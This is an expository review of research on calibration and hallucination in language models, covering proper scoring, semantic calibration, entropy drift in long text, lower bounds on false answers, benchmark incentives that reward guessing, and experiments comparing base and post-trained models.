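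Pretraining might still favour truth over falsehood a little when both are equally common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on text that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, while smaller models trained on the main collection showed no preference. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to the length of the answers. Random errors are partly disfavoured because they have no pattern to learn, whereas a consistent misconception can be as easy to learn as a fact. These were tiny models working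 on mathematics, so I would not apply the percentages to assistants, but the distinction between random and consistent errors probably does apply.

False statements also tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a collection of news articles in which annotators labeled whether reported events had happened. Among the event mentions with a definite label, about 2% were marked certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model can therefore lower its loss by tracking whether a document is reliable, so training can favor representing something like truth.

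### From the ideal predictor to a trained one

The argument from proper penalties describes the predictor with the lowest possible loss, and no trained model is that good. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a model can only represent certain functions, the one with the lowest loss can be miscalibrated. Suppose that two classes are equally common, and that a measurement $x$ is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the first class and between −1 and 3 for the second. The probability of the second class is then 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so minimising the loss selects the miscalibrated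 curve instead.

Błasiok and colleagues then prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its loss. A relabelling is a rule such as "wherever the output is 0.9, report 0.7 instead". If things predicted at 0.9 happen only 70% of the time, this rule lowers the loss by 0.154 nats per case on average. If they happen 90% of the time, no rule can improve on 0.9. A model can pass this test while its loss is far above the minimum. Logistic regression fails this test because an S-shaped curve cannot apply the relabelling it needs.

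A large neural network could apply a simple relabelling with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest, as a heuristic and not a theorem, that a well-trained network has already achieved any reduction in loss that such a relabelling would bring. This also has to be true on new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small training sets so closely that a low training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new pictures, and they were poorly calibrated. Language models train on so much text, often seeing each passage once, that their training loss is close to their loss on new text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found very little left to gain when they recalibrated 45 public checkpoints, or saved versions of models. The loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%.

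Kalai and colleagues give a similar argument for whole responses. They consider multiplying the probability of every response above some probability threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ equals the share of the model's output above the threshold minus the share of the training text above it. If these shares are 70% and 60%, the slope is 0.10, and a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. If training has settled at a minimum and the model can represent this change, the two shares should be equal. This is a weak form of calibration because it compares only two totals at a single threshold.

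### Calibration of meanings

A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens, so the probability of the first token doesn't measure the model's confidence that the answer is Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* whether training on tokens could still produce calibrated confidence in meanings.

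A function, in practice often a second language model, reduces each reply to a short answer and groups replies with the same meaning. Suppose a model answers a question 50 times, and 35 replies mean Paris, 10 mean Lyon and 5 mean Marseille. Its semantic confidence is the share of replies that give the most common answer, here 35/50, or 70%. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% semantic confidence.

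The next step is a theorem about adjustments. Suppose that the model has 70% semantic confidence on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. An obvious repair is to multiply the probability of every reply in the top group by about 0.64 and rescale, which brings the confidence down to 60%. On these questions, the repair lowers the average loss by about 0.023 nats per answer. In general, if $p(z)$ is the probability of a reply $z$ and $c$ is the semantic confidence, the adjusted probability is

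$$\tilde p(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ is in the top group} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is any rule that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such rule lowers its loss. The proof looks at the slope of the loss as the adjustment begins. For questions at a given confidence, the slope is proportional to the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a gap always leaves a saving available. If every gap is zero, the curve is flat at that point, and because it bends upwards in every direction, no larger adjustment can help either.

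But a language model has to make this change one token at a time, rather than to whole replies. Nakkiran and colleagues show that this means multiplying the probability of each candidate token by $1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g$ and rescaling, where $g$ is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will be in the top group. In the example, "Paris" as a first token nearly always leads to a Paris reply, so its factor is about 0.64, while the factor for "Lyon" is 1. "It" could begin a reply about any city. If 70% of the replies that start with "It" end in Paris, its factor is 0.75, and the network can apply that factor only if it can compute the 70% before the city has appeared.

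The result requires that the model be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it begins to write. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right, so researchers can test this condition without an answer key by training a small add-on to the model to predict its answers directly from the question.

The full argument has three links, and only the last has a complete proof:

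1. If a model can predict its own answers, it can easily learn the adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could carry them out, given the right inputs. They don't prove that training would find that circuit.
2. Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment that would still lower the loss. This is an assumption. The nearest theorem covers networks trained to the lowest loss for their size, and it shows that they leave no savings available to a slightly smaller network.
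3. A model with no such adjustment left is semantically calibrated. This is proved.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore present the mechanism as a conjecture and derive testable predictions from it. They predict that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, at least on questions that resemble their training text. Post-training that replaces cross-entropy with rewards or preferences can break this calibration, though the theory doesn't imply that it must. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss, so it should harm calibration less. Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, even in a base model, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. The reasoning helps for the same reason, so it may make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. The experiments, which compare models before and after post-training,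 largely support these predictions.

### Drift in long text

Errors can build up more in a long answer than in a short one, because the model continues text that it wrote itself, although it learned from text that people wrote. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring this effect by comparing the model's average loss per token on human text with its average loss per token on text that it generated. The second average is called the model's entropy and measures how random its choices are. A model is entropy calibrated if the two averages are equal.

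GPT-2 was not calibrated over long stretches of text. Its loss on human text was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely words at each step, but its entropy in long generated text was equivalent to choosing among 61.2. Braverman and colleagues measured this gap and proved that a small average error per token does not rule it out, because in the worst case the gap can grow with the square root of the text's length.

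In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) asked whether larger models would solve the problem. They had base models of 410 million to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. From the trends they report, making a model ten times larger reduces the mismatch by only about a tenth on prose, but by about half on code.

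They attribute the difference to rare tokens. A model sees some tokens only once or twice in training, and if it produces one, it has to continue from unfamiliar text and may start making errors. More data makes each known token more familiar but also introduces new rare ones. In ordinary prose, rare words remain almost as common as the data grows, whereas code relies more on a shared set of frequent tokens. The explanation comes from a much simplified model and was tested on only three collections of text, but the measured trends are close to its predictions.

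Developers can reduce the randomness by making likely tokens even more likely. This raises the loss on human text, because the model gives too little probability to the less common things people write. Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off with instruction tuning, which left the largest models with too little randomness instead of too much. An assistant can therefore write pages of coherent prose even though its base model drifts, but its probabilities match human text less closely.

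Braverman and colleagues showed that, in theory, rescaling the probabilities of whole texts can calibrate a model without raising its loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ texts of just 100 tokens. Cao and colleagues replace the sum with a prediction. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how random the rest of the text would become if the model chose that token. They prove that this calibrates the model without raising the loss, assuming other models can learn to predict the future randomness accurately. The procedure would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, or 50 million for a text of 1,000 tokens, and they describe it as impractical.

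*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a more optimistic result for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. If training finds the lowest next-token loss for a network of suitable size, no test of limited size that looks at $k$ tokens at a time can reliably distinguish the network's output from the training text, however long the document is. This is because a test that could distinguish them could also be used to adjust the network's probabilities and lower the loss. The result is consistent with the measured drift, since real training may not find the lowest loss and the computing time allowed in the proof grows extremely fast with $k$.

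The theorem also implies that if the training text contains only correct derivations, and a small program can check them, nearly all of the network's derivations will be correct. If 5% of the derivations in the text contain an error, about 5% of the network's will too. A model may be unable to match even text that is entirely true. Cao and Vempala give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the number, and no practical model is likely to be able to do that for large enough numbers.

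### Where the conditions fail

Strictly, the theory of semantic calibration applies only to questions drawn from the distribution on which the model trained, and nobody pretrains a model on quiz questions alone. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining text is so large and varied that a model may behave as if it had trained on just those questions. This is plausible for trivia and school mathematics, but less so for questions about last week's news or a company's internal files. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because the correct answers there are not the ones people usually write.

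Calibration is also an average over a set of questions. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 50 geography questions and 50 medical ones, and gets 80% of the geography questions and 60% of the medical ones right. It is perfectly calibrated on the 100 together but overconfident about medicine. Nakkiran and colleagues sketch an extension in which a model is calibrated on each subject separately if it can also tell the subjects apart. Telling geography from medicine should be easy, but the distinction a user cares about, such as between well-documented drugs and obscure ones, may be much harder to make.

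Calibration also depends on the training objective. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, these probabilities are accurate, and a checker awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The model earns 0.58 points on average ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$) if it samples answers with these probabilities, and 0.70 if it always gives the first answer. The reward therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time, which raises its semantic confidence to 100% even though that answer still has only a 70% chance of being right.

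The problem comes from this reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast real events, using five different proper scoring rules as rewards. All five favour honest probabilities in theory, but the resulting models differed in calibration, so a sound incentive does not determine calibration by itself. Most assistants have had some training that lacks even this incentive.

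An assistant's confidence can still be informative without the guarantee. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that, across 20 models, instruction tuning left token probabilities largely uninformative, but agreement among repeated answers remained a reliable signal. Users rarely see that agreement, because a chat window shows only one reply. The reply may include a percentage, but the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues does not cover percentages that a model writes. To get the number it does cover, a user would have to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

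## Mathematical results on false answers

A chatbot usually gives an answer without the probability behind it, so accurate probabilities don't prevent false replies. Kalai and colleagues prove in a 2025 preprint that a well-calibrated base model must write some falsehoods about facts it could not have learned, even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof shows that a calibrated model that does badly at telling true statements from false ones must also do badly at the harder task of writing true ones.

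### Judging statements and writing them

The proof uses an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be entirely true. The other half are plausible falsehoods, all equally likely to appear. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|E|$ plausible falsehoods, the model accepts a statement when it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. For every model,

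$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the model's error rate, meaning the chance that a statement it writes is false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that it gets wrong.
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of plausible true and false statements.
- $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration, the gap between the share of its own output with a probability above $1/|E|$ and the share of the training text above it. Pretraining should make this gap small.

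Suppose the statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model has no information about which is right. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so its test error is one half. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. By the inequality, the error rate is at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

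The proof treats accepted falsehoods and rejected truths separately. Each accepted falsehood makes up more than $1/|E|$ of the model's output but only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. Accepted falsehoods therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the test.

For rejected truths, the proof needs calibration. Suppose rejected truths make up 10% of the test. Half of the test comes from the training text, so they make up 20% of that text. If $\delta$ is zero, statements below the threshold also make up 20% of the model's output. True statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output in this group, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the 20% is false. Miscalibration can reduce the 20% by at most $\delta$. Adding the accepted falsehoods gives the inequality.

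This argument applies to any program that learns to match a body of text, whether or not it uses tokens or transformers. A version with prompts covers answers to questions. In that version, $|V|$ is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong ones. "I don't know" counts as valid, so a birthday question has two valid answers and 364 wrong ones.

### Facts that appear only once

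The inequality is most useful when no program could do well on the test. Kalai and colleagues consider "arbitrary facts", where each question has one correct answer, picked at random, and knowing one answer doesn't help with any other. Birthdays nearly fit this description.

If the training text never gives someone's birthday, nothing the model learned depends on that date, so the date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the model accepts or rejects, its expected error on that part of the test is one half. The inequality doubles this, so the model's error rate must be at least roughly the chance that a new statement from the same source would give a birthday missing from the training text.

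Nobody can count missing birthdays directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how common they are. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of examples in a sample that occur exactly once. Suppose someone adds one more example to a sample of $N$. The added example is new if it occurs only once among all $N+1$. It is as likely as any other example to occur only once, so the chance that it is new equals the expected fraction of the $N+1$ examples that do.

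In this setting, the share of one-offs is the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. The rate is a fraction of examples, not of people. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and eight people's appear ten times each, 20 of the 100 examples are one-offs and the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 28 people appear only once.

Let $W$ be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and $\text{sr}$ the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

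$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The table applies this to birthdays, with 364 wrong dates and a singleton rate of 20%. Any miscalibration still has to be subtracted from the last column.

| Training examples | Deduction for number of wrong dates | Deduction for sample size | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
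| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 32.9 points | No useful minimum |

The rough rule that the error rate is at least the singleton rate therefore holds only for very large samples, partly because the proof rounds generously to get a simple formula. The proof's tighter intermediate terms give a minimum error rate of about 15.5% for a million examples.

Kalai and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error rate of a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in the text and, for everyone else, guesses each date with equal probability. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. All its errors concern people whose birthdays never appear in the text, and the number of birthdays that appear once only indicates how many such people there are. A real network may also fail to learn a fact it has seen once, which would add errors.

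Kalai and Vempala had already connected the Good–Turing estimate with hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Their version covered statements without prompts and did not allow for "I don't know". The later work includes prompts and allows for that response, so removing errors from the training text and including examples of people admitting ignorance would not be enough to stop a base model from making things up.

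### Why a calibrated model writes falsehoods

Good calibration can lead to false statements. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, since each date is right one time in 365. The falsehoods appear when the program draws one of those dates and prints it, so that the reader sees "15 June" without its tiny probability.

Suppose that a model knows every birthday in its training text, and that 20% of questions concern people whom the text leaves out. The people who wrote the text always gave a date. The model could deal with the missing birthdays in several ways:

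| Reply about a missing birthday | False answers, out of all answers | Miscalibration $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| A random date | 19.9% | 0 |
| Always 1 January | 19.9% | 19.9 points |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 20 points |

The abstaining model never misleads anyone, but it is badly calibrated by the theorem's measure, which compares the model's text with human text. People rarely write about a birthday to say that they don't know it, so a model's text stops resembling its sources if it admits ignorance whenever it should. A user instead wants an honest indication of whether a particular answer is right. For the missing birthdays, "I don't know" gives that indication, unlike a random date. The model that always picks 1 January is also miscalibrated but makes as many errors as one that guesses at random, so giving up calibration does not help unless the model abstains.

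Calibrated confidence does not rule out false answers either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong, report 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. A model that was always right but reported 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error. Someone who read the first model's confidence would know not to trust its answers, but many people would read only the answers.

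Kalai and colleagues conclude that post-training should make models poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense. A model could lose calibration because it has learned to abstain or because it has learned to bluff, so the loss is not a bad sign in itself. We can tell which happened only by examining the model's answers.

### Where the singleton bound is weak

Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, because a published work usually appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. But invented references have been a well-known kind of hallucination, like the nonexistent economics paper that ChatGPT praised as a classic. These errors don't contradict the theorem,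 which only sets a minimum error rate, but they do show that frequent repetition of a fact doesn't guarantee that a model will get it right.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may cause the false references, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. By the same inequality, a model will write falsehoods however much text it is trained on if even the best setting of its parameters leaves a large error on the Is-It-Valid test. The trigram model that could not separate the correct uses of "her mind" and "his mind" is an example.

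Some questions are too hard for any practical computer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can distinguish the right decryption from a wrong one much better than chance, so a calibrated model that outputs a decryption will nearly always be wrong. More training text wouldn't help, but the model could still output "I don't know."

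The bound also assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it fails. For example, someone researching their great-grandparents asks mostly about people who aren't in the text, so an average that includes questions about Einstein's birthday greatly understates the error rate for them. The assumption that answers are random can make the estimated error rate too high. A model can guess an unseen nationality correctly more often than an unseen birthday, for example, because a surname gives some information about nationality.

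In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support their theory. But when Miao and Kearns treated the bound as an exact equation to try to measure each term's contribution, the numbers varied a lot with the type of model, its size and the data, so they rely only on the general pattern. I would likewise treat the 18% in the birthday example as an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast for any chatbot.

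Miscalibration can also be hard to measure. Kalai and colleagues say that an auditor can estimate $\delta$ by comparing training text with text from the model. Miao and Kearns point out that miscalibration depends on the true distribution, which people often cannot observe in real applications. An auditor would need access to the training text and the model's probabilities, and a count of the plausible falsehoods, which is 364 for a person's birthday but unknown for a biography.

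*Innovation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no semantic notion of truth, because a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could have produced. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it is true. The 2025 preprint instead separates valid statements from errors, but it has to assume that the training text contains no errors. The bound does not count falsehoods that a model can learn directly from real training text.

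### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, so the theorem for base models does not explain why assistants still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade assistants. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. On 3,650 birthday questions that it can't answer, a model that guesses will score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements, while a model that abstains will score zero.

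A search engine doesn't change this incentive, because guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a partly false answer.

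These scores can influence a model without being part of its training, since developers use them to choose between training data, methods and finished models. The mathematics proves that guessing gets the best score, but it doesn't show whether, or how much, the scores cause assistants to guess. Developers can also accept a lower score, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which the *GPT-5 System Card* lists as the successor to o4-mini. The newer model's accuracy on SimpleQA was two points lower, but it gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions, compared with 75% for o4-mini.

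OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the test's questions or reference answers are faulty, so o4-mini's two-point lead in accuracy is a poor reason to prefer it. These faults are far too few to explain the 49-point difference in wrong answers.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering then earns, on average,

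$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The preprint misprints the 75% penalty as 2, but the version published in *Nature* in 2026 has the correct figure.) A model that is 60% sure should answer at the 50% threshold, where it would gain 0.2 points on average. It should abstain at the 75% threshold, where it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

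With OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the scores per 100 questions would be:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

The newer model scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. But if each wrong answer loses 1 point or more, both models score lower than a program that never answers. The newer model abstains far more often than the older one, but not often enough for someone who would rather have no answer than one that is probably wrong.

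Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry, and a model can't choose the right level of caution without being told how serious a mistake would be. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and hold back where a mistake would do more harm.

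They tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini again, with and without a stated rule. Without one, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong. When the question included a rule that abstaining would earn nothing, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and it narrowly beat o4-mini on accuracy. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so when GPT-5-mini abstained without the rule, that was a useful sign that its answer would usually have been wrong.

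Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule stated, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also its right answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank GPT-5 lower with the method than without it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, the method raised all four models' scores. Scores also rose with a stated penalty of zero, but in that case the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

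The models didn't fully follow the stated rules. They abstained more when the threshold was higher, but without the consistency check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" may therefore not be enough. These were the models available in February 2026, and later ones may follow such instructions better. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows the rules stated in a test may still guess in an ordinary conversation.

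### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no computable language model can avoid false answers entirely. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a standard technique from the theory of computation. They number all the models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this holds for any architecture, training method or prompt, and concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations instead of eliminating them.

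The theorem is correct, but it defines hallucination so broadly that even a model that answers everything with "I don't know" counts as hallucinating. The proof also chooses the "correct" answers to make each model on the list fail, and a single mistake counts as failure. The theorem doesn't put a minimum on how often models are wrong about questions that people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply, accepts that errors must exist but disputes how common they have to be. A model could fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely be wrong. If question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time and so on, a model that fails on every question after the twentieth will make about one mistake in a million.

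Kalai and colleagues cite two papers, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), as showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. For example, a model that writes only references it has seen will never invent one, but it will also never produce a real reference that was missing from its training text. This trade-off matters for a program that has to produce everything valid, but someone who asks a single question needs only one correct answer or an admission that the model doesn't have one.

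Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations such as 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and their theorem doesn't rule it out because it is badly calibrated as a model of human text. The example refutes the claim that every language model must make things up, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose assistant could avoid doing so and still be useful.

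Such an assistant would have to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that this takes much less computation than getting every answer right, and that it can even be easier for a weaker model. A small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some ability in the language has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

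## Experiments comparing models before and after post-training

An assistant can flag or withhold its doubtful answers only if some signal in its output or network distinguishes them from reliable ones. The theory of calibration predicts that base models have such a signal and that post-training can damage it. Researchers can test this by asking a base model and the assistant made from it the same questions, since developers of open models often publish both.

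### Multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of test because the answer is a single token, the letter, and the probability the model gives it is the model's confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on these questions when they came in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence, a measure now called P(True). This measure worked better when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts at the question. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, but the predicted probabilities rose appropriately when the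 prompt contained a relevant document or a hint.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included calibration plots for the model before and after post-training. The base model's accuracy matched its confidence closely, and the post-trained model's matched less closely. The average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, so the model had not become less knowledgeable. Some individual scores changed much more. A chemistry exam score rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, and the SAT writing score fell from 90.9% to 84.1%.

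Newer open models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six assistants with their base models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They ran each assistant with and without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The table gives calibration error in percentage points, calculated from the probabilities of all four options.

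| Model | Base model | Assistant without chat format | Assistant with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

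Post-training caused most of the increase, and the chat format added about 3 points. Post-training also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, even though the models' probabilities became a worse guide to whether their answers were right. The effect on calibration varied widely between models. Without the chat format, calibration worsened by about 2 points in the larger Llama and about 32 in the smaller Gemma, so post-training doesn't have to worsen calibration much.

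### Fifty answers to each question

Because most people who use a chatbot want an answer in words, Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence, or agreement among a model's repeated answers. They used school word problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). Each prompt included five examples showing whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. A model answered each question 50 times. They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

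Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one that other developers had fine-tuned on example responses, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. Because all three share the same pretraining, the comparison helps identify the cause of miscalibration. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, which fits the theory's prediction. However, this is only one family of models, and other measurements suggest that supervised fine-tuning also somewhat harms calibration.

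Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and more accurate base models did not have lower calibration errors. A small base model is wrong more often, but its answers agree less often, so its confidence is lower. Earlier studies found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, so this result may apply only when confidence is measured by agreement among answers. For overconfident assistants, calibration error fell as accuracy rose, but mostly because less room for error remained. A model that gives the same answer every time has 100% confidence, so its calibration error equals its error rate, which is 40 points at 60% accuracy and 10 points at 90%.

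Base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, but calibrated when they had to answer at once. Underconfidence can arise when, for example, 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over various wrong ones. The model's semantic confidence is then 60%, but its most common answer is right. If this happens on nearly every problem, the most common answer is right nearly 100% of the time. A single reply is right only 60% of the time, so a person would have to ask repeatedly and take the most common answer to get the higher accuracy. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

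Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their theory's central condition, that a model must be able to predict its own answers before it starts writing. They trained a small add-on to do this for five Qwen2.5 base models in each of the three styles, using the school problems. Calibration was good where the add-on predicted the answers well. It was poor for step-by-step reasoning, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The theory predicts this correlation, although the evidence comes from 15 cases on one set of questions.

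### Rewards that favour confident answers

Training on human preferences could cause overconfidence if the scoring model rates confident replies more highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. They attached confidence scores out of 10 to the replies, regardless of quality, and recorded which reply the scoring model rated higher.

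| What the scoring model compared | Its choice |
|---|---|
| Better and worse reply, no confidence scores | The worse reply in 8% of pairs |
| Better reply with confidence 0–3, worse reply with 7–10 | The worse reply in 59% |
| Two copies of the better reply, one with high confidence and one with low | The confident copy in 97% |
| Two copies of the worse reply, one with high confidence and one with low | The confident copy in 87% |

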